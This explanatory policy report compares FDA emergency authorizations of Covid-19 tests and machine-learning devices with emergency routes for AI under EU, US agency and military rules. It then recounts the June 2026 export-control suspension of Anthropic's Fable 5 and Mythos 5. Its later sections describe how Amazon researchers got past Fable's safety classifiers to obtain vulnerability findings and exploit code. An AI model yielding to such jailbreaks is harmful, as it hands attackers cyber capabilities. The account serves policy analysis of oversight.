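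On June 19 the FDA asked laboratories and health workers to stop using the tests it had removed from the notification list, review earlier results and consider retesting patients with an authorized test, according to the American Hospital Association's *FDA issues guidance on removed COVID-19 antibody tests* (2020). This left the decision to each laboratory, which had the patients' names but would also have to admit to them that its results were doubtful. Nobody had to report how many patients they contacted.

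Chembio's shares fell by more than 60% the day after the revocation. Newsday (2020) reported that the company lost $7.8 million in the quarter, compared with $3.2 million a year before, and that executives blamed the loss on the revocation. Chembio applied for an EUA for a revised test on September 8, and six days later the FDA told it that it could not sell the test while the application was pending. The revocation did not directly apply outside the United States, and Chembio said in its report for that quarter that it still planned to fill existing orders from Brazil for its Covid-19 tests.

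### Why unreviewed tests stayed so long

The FDA could quickly remove tests that had missed a deadline, because staff only had to check whether an application had arrived. The agency announced its first removals on May 21, 2020, three days after the deadline for antibody tests already on sale, according to the CDC's *FDA Removes Several COVID-19 Antibody Tests and Provides Additional Information* (2020). Its list had 28 names by late May and 42 by mid-June. But a missed deadline is weak evidence of poor quality, and some good tests were probably removed along with the bad ones.

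Removing a test took far longer when it depended on a review. Companies could keep selling their tests while they waited, so slow reviews favored the weakest applicants, such as the maker of the antibody test that stayed listed for 359 days before the FDA refused it. By December 2021, the average review took about 101 days for an antibody test and 56 for an antigen test.

At the end of September 2021, 412 tests had emergency use authorizations, and the FDA did not object to the use of another 370 that it had not reviewed. It did not know whether developers were making or distributing those 370, or whether laboratories were using them.

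The FDA was only partly responsible for this. Most of the 370 tests were laboratory-developed, and the HHS policy of August 2020 had stopped the agency from requiring review of those. The policy did not restrict the agency's authority over the other 85, which came from commercial manufacturers.

On November 15, 2021, HHS dropped its policy, and the FDA stopped adding tests to the lists and began to phase the lists out. Developers who had applied before February 1, 2021, had 45 days to confirm that they still wanted a review. If a developer did not reply, the FDA would decline to review its test and expect the developer to stop offering it.

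Tests had previously stayed on the list by default, but under the new rule an old application lapsed unless its developer responded. By April 11, 2022, only 68 tests were left on the lists, 51 of them laboratory-developed. The GAO does not report how many of the others had lapsed because their developers did not respond, how many the FDA had refused and how many it had authorized. But a fall from 370 to 68 in little more than six months, after a year and a half of growth, suggests that much of the list consisted of tests whose makers had little interest in defending them. The FDA could have asked at least the commercial developers to respond a year earlier.

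### Deciding in advance when to stop

In its May 2022 report, the GAO made a single recommendation, that the FDA develop a policy on enforcement discretion for unauthorized tests in future emergencies, including the conditions under which the agency would begin and end it. FDA officials had told the auditors they hoped never to have to consider the use of unauthorized tests again. The GAO replied that a new disease could again exceed the country's testing capacity, and that without such a policy hundreds of tests of uncertain accuracy could remain available for a long time. HHS agreed with the recommendation.

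The FDA's September 2025 guidance comes fairly close to meeting it, but sets no date or number for ending such a policy. The guidance probably would not have ended the 2020 policy much sooner.

By the fall of 2020, FDA officials thought the policy's risks were beginning to outweigh its benefits, but it ran for another year. They needed something to force a decision more than they needed a list of factors. The two measures that did remove tests from the FDA's lists, in May 2020 and November 2021, each set a deadline and stated the consequence of missing it.

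### From emergency to ordinary status

Most EUAs for Covid-19 tests have ended, or will end, without any finding of fault. An EUA can end when the test's maker obtains full marketing authorization, when the maker asks the FDA to revoke the EUA, or when the emergency declaration ends.

Few makers pursued full authorization in the first two years. By the end of 2021, the FDA had granted it to two Covid-19 tests, out of about 420 tests and sample collection devices with EUAs. The FDA required more validation data than it had accepted for the EUA, and a maker already selling its test legally had little reason to pay for more studies while the declaration had no end date. The availability of fully authorized tests could in principle have been grounds for revoking other tests' EUAs, but none of the 16 revocations by the end of 2021 was for that reason.

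The agency began preparing test makers for the change on December 22, 2021, when it published draft guidance on moving devices from EUAs to full marketing authorization. It wanted them to plan ahead so they could keep distributing their tests after the declaration ended.

Test makers had a long time to plan. The public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the declaration that supports the EUAs is a separate legal act and, as the HHS Office of Inspector General notes, can outlast the emergency. It remained in force throughout 2025. In June 2026, the health secretary gave makers 180 days' notice that it will end on December 26.

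A maker that waited for that announcement to start its studies would have had little time, since the traditional route can take more than a year. But the notice period also gives laboratories time to switch to another test and use up or return their stock. Chembio's customers had no such period because the FDA had concluded that the test itself was dangerous.

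## Emergency routes that already exist for AI systems

A regulator can make an emergency exception only where a rule already applies. The FDA could let Chembio sell its antibody kit on less evidence than usual because the law otherwise barred the company from selling it. If a product needs no permission, its maker can release it, and a regulator has no requirement to relax in a crisis.

For five uses of AI, the rules and exceptions are as follows:

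| Use of AI | Rule in ordinary times | Emergency exception |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software in the United States | FDA clearance or approval before sale | EUA or enforcement discretion |
| High-risk systems in the European Union | Conformity assessment before sale, with duties that start in December 2027 or later | Temporary authorization under Article 46 of the AI Act |
| High-impact AI in US federal agencies | Minimum safeguards | Waiver by the agency's chief AI officer |
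| Autonomous weapons of the US military | Senior review before development and before fielding | Waiver for urgent military need |
| Release of a frontier model in the United States | No federal permit | None |

### Machine-learning devices with an EUA

The FDA used its Covid-19 powers on software as well as test kits. On March 24, 2020, the health secretary declared that circumstances justified emergency use of medical devices in general. Under that declaration, the FDA authorized at least three products built with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules.

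CLEWICU, from the Israeli company CLEW Medical, analyzes the vital signs, nursing notes, drugs and laboratory results of adults in intensive care. It warns staff when a patient is likely to need a breathing tube, or drugs to support blood pressure, within eight hours. In its letter of May 26, 2020, the FDA concluded from two studies that the system "may be effective." In one, CLEW ran the software on the records of past patients, and the other examined how people used it. The FDA did not limit the software to people with Covid-19, because it thought hospitals could not feasibly do so in an emergency.

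The makers reported these results for the three devices:

| Device and what it predicts or detects | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEWICU, need for a breathing tube | 53.7% | Not given | 4.7% |
| CLEWICU, need for blood-pressure drugs | 56.9% | Not given | 18.5% |
| COViage, need for mechanical ventilation | 72.0% | 50.9% | 18.6% |
| COViage, need for blood-pressure drugs | 70.8% | 53.2% | 20.5% |
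| Tiger Tech armband, signs of infection | 98.6% | 94.5% | About 76% |

*CLEWICU* (2020), CLEW Medical's instructions for users, gives a median warning time of 3.9 hours before a patient needed a breathing tube. It also reports that only 4.7% of warnings were correct, so staff would get about 20 false alarms for every correct one. The software can still be useful, because a false alarm may take up only a minute of a nurse's time at the bedside and a correct one may save a life. But the FDA justified the authorization partly by the prospect of fewer false alarms, and its letter gave no false-alarm rate for ordinary monitors as a comparison.

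The software also depended heavily on complete records. It identified 53.7% of the patients who went on to need a breathing tube when all 80 types of data were available, but 25.9% when only 26 were, which CLEW considered a reasonable worst case. It was authorized to help overwhelmed units, but it would have performed worse in those that had fallen behind on their charting.

A week after the authorization, CLEW told the FDA that it had corrected the validation results on which the agency had based its decision. MedTech Dive had reported from the original figures that 5.5% of patients flagged for respiratory failure went on to need a breathing tube. The corrected instructions give a slightly lower figure, 4.7%. The FDA accepted the new tables on June 30.

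CLEW applied for ordinary clearance on March 18, 2020, before it had the EUA, and received it on January 9, 2021, according to the FDA's database entry (2021). The emergency route saved about seven and a half months. The FDA cleared CLEWICU to predict hemodynamic instability, the condition that calls for blood-pressure drugs, as Brusco (2021) reported in a trade magazine. The model for respiratory failure, which was right less than one time in 20, had only the EUA.

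COViage, from the California company Dascena, takes seven facts from a Covid-19 patient's record (age, sex, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and two blood-pressure readings) and labels the patient "high risk" or "not high risk". It does this only once, as soon as the record contains all seven, even if the patient stays for weeks. The FDA authorized it on September 24, 2020.

According to Dascena's *COViage Instructions for Use*, the company tested the software on patients admitted to three hospitals between March 1 and June 3, 2020. None of the hospitals had supplied training data, which makes this a better test than many pandemic models had. The test was small, though. The instructions give percentages without patient counts, but the width of the confidence intervals implies that only 24 patients needed blood-pressure drugs and 25 needed ventilation.

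A COViage label gave doctors little information about a patient's risk. About 15% of the patients in the test needed blood-pressure drugs, including 20.5% of those labeled high risk and 8.5% of the others. The software labeled half of all patients high risk. Choosing half at random would catch about 12 of the 24 patients who deteriorated, while COViage caught 17. That is probably better than chance, so the software can meet a standard of "may be effective", but a hospital could not safely ration beds by it. The test also stopped in early June 2020, and the authorization has stayed in effect through every later variant and change in treatment.

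The third device, the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, is an armband with light sensors that reads the pulse for three to five minutes. A model then checks the readings for signs of abnormal clotting, which is common in Covid-19 but also occurs in sepsis and cancer. The FDA authorized it in March 2021 for screening people who had passed a temperature check, in places such as schools, airports and theme parks. In a hospital study of 467 people without symptoms, the armband flagged 68 of the 69 who had the virus and about 22 of the 398 who did not.

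In that study, three-quarters of the armband's alerts were correct because 15% of the participants were infected. In an airport where 1% of travelers were infected, the same error rates would make about 15% of alerts correct. The FDA presented the armband as a screening device and warned against using it to diagnose or rule out an infection. It could have been useful if a PCR test had followed each alert.

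### What the FDA asked for afterwards

The conditions on CLEWICU resembled those on test kits. CLEW had to report adverse events, get the FDA's agreement before changing the software, and keep a record of every hospital that used it. It could keep that record through its software licenses, which let it track its product more reliably than any test maker could track its kits.

The letter to CLEW did not require an independent evaluation, the condition that had exposed the problems with Chembio's kit. It also did not require CLEW to collect more data on accuracy. The FDA therefore had to rely on reports of harm, though a missed prediction is as hard to notice as a false test result.

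The FDA also waived its manufacturing quality control rules for both CLEWICU and COViage, along with the requirement that makers report corrections and removals to the agency. Such actions ordinarily produce a public recall record.

FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs* still listed all three devices in March 2026. According to FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)*, their authorizations will lapse on December 26, 2026, when the declarations for medical devices and for tests both end. By then hospitals will have been able to use COViage for more than six years based on a test that included about two dozen deteriorating patients.

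### AI under enforcement discretion

Some AI products entered use in 2020 with no review of their new functions. That April, the FDA said it would not object if makers of imaging equipment modified their products in certain ways without the usual permission. *FDA relaxes rules on imaging modifications for COVID-19*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, lists changes the policy allowed to image-analysis software. Makers could add tools to measure the lungs, point out findings that often accompany Covid-19 (such as cloudy patches on a CT scan), or follow a patient's response to treatment.

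The FDA did not extend this policy to stronger claims. AuntMinnie reports that the changes the agency considered risky included claims that software could diagnose or triage Covid-19 on its own, distinguish it from other lung diseases, or predict a patient's outcome. Aidoc, which sells AI tools to radiologists, announced that it would market its software for CT scans under this policy and acknowledged that the FDA had neither cleared nor approved it.

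The FDA's exemption for imaging software was a better use of enforcement discretion than its exemption for all commercial antibody tests the month before. It covered only modest functions and kept review for the claims most likely to mislead a doctor. Software that predicted outcomes, such as CLEWICU, needed an EUA. Both policies had the same weakness, because they let makers decide whether their own products were exempt.

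### Pandemic models in the research literature

The devices that reached the FDA were a small part of what researchers built, and academic reviewers found most of the rest unusable. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, examined models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. They began with 2,212 studies from 2020, kept the 62 that passed a quality screen, and judged none of them fit for clinical use.

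Some of the faults they described would have made a bad model look excellent. Researchers often drew their data from public image collections that overlapped, so a model could be tested on scans it had been trained on. Some used X-rays of children aged one to five as examples of patients without Covid-19 and X-rays of adults as examples of patients with it. A model could then score well by telling children from adults.

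*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster et al., 2020), a BMJ review updated as new studies appeared, covered a wider range. Its fourth update assessed 606 models and validations that, like COViage, concerned how people would fare. The reviewers rated 545 at high risk of bias and 29 at low risk. The most common fault was too small a sample, in two-thirds of cases.

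They also recorded how well models performed on new patients, using the C index. This is the probability that a model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Among the studies at low risk of bias, those that developed a model reported values from 0.77 to 0.93. In external validations, the range was 0.56 to 0.78.

These reviews cover models built with the methods of 2020, which have little in common with current general-purpose systems, but their findings about validation are more relevant today. Developers working in a hurry usually had too few patients and often tested on contaminated data, yet their reported results looked good. A regulator could not have detected these problems if it had authorized the models on the makers' data alone, as the FDA did with antibody tests before the National Cancer Institute began checking them.

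### Recalls of AI devices since the pandemic

AI devices that came through the ordinary route also fail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that makers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%). Half of those recalls came within 1.2 years of the FDA's decision. Most of the recalled devices had gone through the 510(k) route, and only 13 of the 43 had a reported study of clinical performance.

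*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* used a statistical model and found that missing information on clinical studies was among the factors most strongly associated with recall. Few devices left the market permanently, perhaps because companies can often correct software with an update.

The association does not prove that a clinical study would have prevented the faults, since makers that skip studies may also be less careful in other ways. The 4.8% is also a minimum, because it counts only faults that somebody noticed, and the newest devices have had little time to show any. For CLEWICU and COViage, the FDA also waived the rule on reporting corrections, so recall counts could miss faults in the devices it authorized on the least evidence.

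### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has an emergency exception written specifically for AI. The Act classes certain systems as high-risk, including AI for biometric identification, critical infrastructure, hiring and policing, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Before selling or using such a system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a procedure to establish that the system meets the Act's requirements. The EU AI Act's *Article 46* lets a national authority allow the system into use before the procedure is finished. It works as follows:

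1. Someone makes a justified request to the market surveillance authority of a member state, the body that polices products on sale there.
2. The authority may authorize a specific system, within its own country, for exceptional reasons. The permitted reasons are public security, the protection of people's life and health, environmental protection, and the protection of key industrial and infrastructural assets.
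3. The authority must first conclude that the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
4. The authorization lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the conformity assessment, which must happen "without undue delay".
5. The authority informs the European Commission, the EU's executive, and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorization counts as justified.
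6. If a member state objects, or the Commission considers the authorization unlawful or the finding of compliance unfounded, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. If it finds the authorization unjustified, the national authority must withdraw it.

Police and civil protection authorities have a faster route. In an urgent situation, they may start using a system without authorization, for exceptional reasons of public security or because of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety. They must request authorization during or after the use, without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard all results and outputs.

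### Whether Article 46 waives the procedure or the substance

As written, Article 46 of the EU AI Act waives only the conformity assessment procedure. The authority must still find that the system meets the usual requirements on risk management, training data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. European authorities have no equivalent of the FDA's "may be effective" standard, and providers' other duties under the Act still apply.

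In practice the difference may be narrower. The article does not specify how much evidence an authority needs to conclude that a system complies. An official with a week to decide would have to rely largely on the provider's own documents, much as the FDA relied on Chembio's. The official could then find full compliance on evidence that would support only "may be effective". The faster route for police goes further, because officers can use a system for a time without any finding that it complies with the requirements.

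The emergency route in Article 46 saves time mainly where an outside body would otherwise have to assess the system. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out the ordinary conformity assessment itself. Among those uses, outside assessment applies mainly to biometric systems such as facial recognition. It also applies to AI in products that already need it. The maker of a hiring tool can therefore certify its own product in ordinary times, but under Article 46 it would need a public authority to agree that the tool complies.

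For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices, only the exceptions in those laws apply. A pandemic diagnostic would therefore not go through Article 46, and the European counterpart of the CLEWICU authorization would come under the medical device rules.

The duty to discard outputs is stricter than anything the FDA imposed in 2020, when it only asked laboratories to consider retesting patients. But deleting a facial-recognition match does not undo the arrest that followed it. The duty also applies only when an authority refuses a request after urgent use. If the Commission finds an ordinary authorization unjustified, the article requires the authorization to be withdrawn but does not mention the outputs produced in the meantime.

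Article 46 also sets no maximum period. An authorization lasts until the assessment is complete, which is a more definite limit than the end of a declared emergency that can run for almost seven years, but the assessment has no deadline beyond "without undue delay." The FDA's experience with its notification lists suggests that a company already selling its product will not hurry.

### An exception that arrived before its rule

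The requirements that Article 46 refers to were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed high-risk uses and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers mainly cited late technical standards and delays in setting up the national authorities.

The regulation did not change Article 46, which has applied since August 2, 2026, as originally planned. But the assessment requirement it makes an exception to is not yet in force, so a city that wants to put an unassessed AI system in charge of its water supply in a crisis this winter does not need an emergency authorization under the AI Act.

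Even after December 2027, the rule will not yet apply to many systems. A high-risk system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a few purposes. A court or independent authority must normally authorize each use beforehand. In an urgent case, officers may start without authorization but must request it within 24 hours. If they do not get it, they must stop and delete the results.

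The July regulation also gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems built on their provider's own general-purpose model, which would cover much of what the leading AI companies sell. Article 46, which covers emergency authorizations, still names only national market surveillance authorities. The regulation gives the AI Office their enforcement powers but doesn't mention emergency authorizations, so it seems unsettled who could grant one for such a system.

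### Waivers in US agencies and the military

The US government's rules for its own use of AI have exceptions. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in memorandum M-25-21. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test such a system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, and provide for human oversight and appeals. An agency that cannot meet these requirements has to stop using the system.

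An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these practices for a particular system. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its setting and find in writing that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must track waivers and report them to OMB.

An agency can grant a waiver under the OMB memorandum without anyone first declaring an emergency, and the ground of impeding critical operations is broad enough to cover most crises. The larger difference from an EUA is that the agency that wants to use a system also grants the waiver, whereas the FDA did not itself use the tests it authorized. The agency must report the waiver to OMB, which gives an outsider a chance to notice a bad decision, but only after the agency has made it.

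The Pentagon has a narrower exception for weapons that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review many such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, they check that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense may waive this review, but not the legal review.

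This waiver is closer to an emergency authorization in purpose, since it exists entirely for speed. But it removes the senior review altogether, whereas an EUA replaces a demanding review with a lighter one. The remaining check is a lawyer's opinion on whether the weapon is lawful, which doesn't establish that it works well.

Pressure to move faster is growing. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The memorandum also requires the systems these agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

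### Frontier models

None of these rules governs the release of a general-purpose model as such. A frontier model is not a medical device unless someone markets it as one, and the AI Act does not class it as high-risk unless someone builds it into a high-risk use. In the United States, a developer can release one to the public without federal approval.

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered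 and give the government access to it.

The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", not before public release. Developers and the government jointly choose these partners, who get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A separate provision directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

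Order 14409 has no emergency clause and does not need one, because it specifies that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance, the requirements such a clause would waive. Its early access for partners resembles one part of an EUA, the power to limit who may distribute and use a product. But the FDA could enforce that limit, while a developer that skips the trusted partners and releases its model to everyone breaks no rule in the order.

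The Congressional Research Service points to other weaknesses of a voluntary scheme. Major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

Even without a licensing law, the government can restrict an AI model under laws written for other purposes. In June 2026, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to frontier models. This power lets officials stop a release, but it does not give developers a standard to meet beforehand.

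Three proposals in Congress would come closer to a rule. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FDA grants EUAs as exceptions to this kind of requirement, so an emergency clause would matter most in this proposal. Without one, if an unapproved model were urgently needed, a regulator could only wait for the approval process to finish or decline to enforce the law. The FDA declined to enforce its requirements for antibody tests in 2020, and its officials came to regret it.

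Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Under a law that only lets the government block models, a developer may release its model unless the regulator blocks it, so an emergency would call for faster blocking rather than faster approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for certain unintended actions of their models. If evaluators already knew a model well, they could judge an urgent request in days, which the FDA could not do with hundreds of unfamiliar tests. But most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and until then the regulator would lack this knowledge.

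## The withdrawal and return of two AI models in June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government wanted to restrict two frontier models but had no licensing law for doing so, so it used export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. The effect was close to an emergency revocation. Anthropic shut off both models within hours of receiving the order, and the public version came back 19 days later. The government published no standard for either decision.

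### Three days in public use

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive work under a program called Project Glasswing.

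Fable's main safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set them to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about this on the evening of Thursday, June 11. At least five other companies called that night or the next morning.

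According to a source at Anthropic, the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic left them up. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a license. This covered citizens of allied countries and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both. Its older models stayed available. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

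### The government's reasons

Commerce's letter gave no details of its concern, so the public explanation comes mostly from officials and their allies. David Sacks, a presidential adviser who had earlier run the administration's AI policy, gave the fullest early account, reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a trusted partner had broken through the guardrails that separated Fable from Mythos's cyber abilities. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had patched the flaw. CyberScoop reports that officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable, foreign adversaries could too.

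The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) offers a possible explanation, citing a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

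Officials also complained about Anthropic's attitude. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order, under which cooperation is voluntary.

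In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, defended the decision before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said (S&P Global, 2026). He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, does such assessments. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the letter, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been quick. But the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, so it already had some knowledge to draw on.

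### Anthropic's objections

On the day of the directive, Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow, that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that other public models could do the same things. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that no developer can prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling a model over one would stop new releases across the industry.

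The argument about other models is the strongest, because anyone who has Amazon's report can test it. Anthropic later tested it and found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the order did not keep anything in Amazon's report from an attacker, who could have used the Chinese model, which the Commerce Department cannot switch off.

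Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a large stake in the result. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, an outside expert with whom Anthropic had shared the report, agreed with the company and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. But the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities Amazon found. Officials feared that the same method gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos, and weaker models' success on a few easy cases does not rule that out.

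The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to help. A source close to the company told Fox Business that it never refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade it to pull the model. In both accounts, the government asked for a voluntary withdrawal before it used its legal powers, and the company did not agree. By Anthropic's account, it had 90 minutes to decide and did not know what the threat was.

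### How access came back

Talks continued daily for two weeks. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and agencies. Fable stayed under the controls. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

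On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day. His reason, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, was an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He did not say what level of risk would have kept the controls in place.

Between the order and its withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the method in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the method in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure is the company's own and covers only one technique, so it is weak evidence that the classifier would block a new one. Chembio had likewise tested its new cut-off on the samples that exposed the fault.

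CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. This weakens the case for the order, though good safeguards can still fail against a particular trick.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for official testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak. The draft would score four things:

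- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily someone could find out about it

Such a scale would have given the two sides something definite to argue about in June, but so far it is largely the work of companies whose models it would be used to judge.

### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

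While Fable was still offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which nobody outside the company had used yet. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices wanted the model to go only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. A source said this was because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

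OpenAI agreed to the government's request for a limited preview and announced it on June 26 in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). In the same paragraph, the company said it did not want this to become the long-term default, because the arrangement kept the best tools from users, including the people who defend computer systems.

CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions, and it became available to the public on July 9. *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not explain what the changes were. Altman approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick."

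Officials disagreed in public about what had happened. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source describing a "green light" from the administration, but also a White House official who insists that no permission "is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. The following week, Kessler warned in his House testimony that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit developers that skip the voluntary route. Companies that saw a competitor lose its two best models for more than two weeks will probably take Kessler's warning more seriously than the White House official's assurance.

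The limited preview was still milder than the order against Anthropic. The government could test GPT-5.6 before anyone depended on it, and waiting 13 days for a new product harms customers much less than suddenly losing one they already use.

### Fast to stop, slow to restart

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From Amazon's first call to the end of public access to Fable 5 | About one day |
| From the Commerce letter to the end of public access | Under five hours |
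| From the letter to permission for a partial return of Mythos 5 | 14 days |
| From the letter to the public return of Fable 5 | 19 days |
| From the limited preview of GPT-5.6 to its public release | 13 days |

The clearest finding is the speed of the shutdown. Anthropic hosts its models, so it could stop new use of Fable without retrieving anything. Chembio's recall stayed open for almost 14 months because the kits were in laboratories around the country.

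That speed depended on conditions that may not hold next time. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A provider that went to court first, or was based abroad, might not have complied so quickly. Nobody could shut down an open-weight model this way. Even for Fable, the shutdown stopped only future requests, and users kept any code they had already generated.

The shutdown was also much broader than the order. The government wanted to exclude foreign nationals, but American users lost access too. Anthropic does not collect its users' nationality, for privacy reasons. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a law firm, points out that if Anthropic had collected this information, it could have cut off far fewer people. A regulator that wants to withdraw a model from only some users therefore has to decide beforehand how the provider will tell them apart and whether doing so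 is worth the loss of privacy.

Restarting took 19 days, partly because no procedure existed. Nobody outside the talks knew what Anthropic had to show, to whom, or by when. In an emergency authorization, officials can justify acting on thin evidence if they can reverse a mistake quickly, and these officials could not be sure they could.

### Customers and allies

Some customers had already built on Fable in its three days on the market. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for business users, warned that the suspension could interrupt sales platforms, coding tools and automated workflows that called the models. Switching to another model would keep work going, but companies might have to check the new model against their own policies, contracts or industry rules. The firm advised customers to find every product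 that could call the suspended models, including through another vendor.

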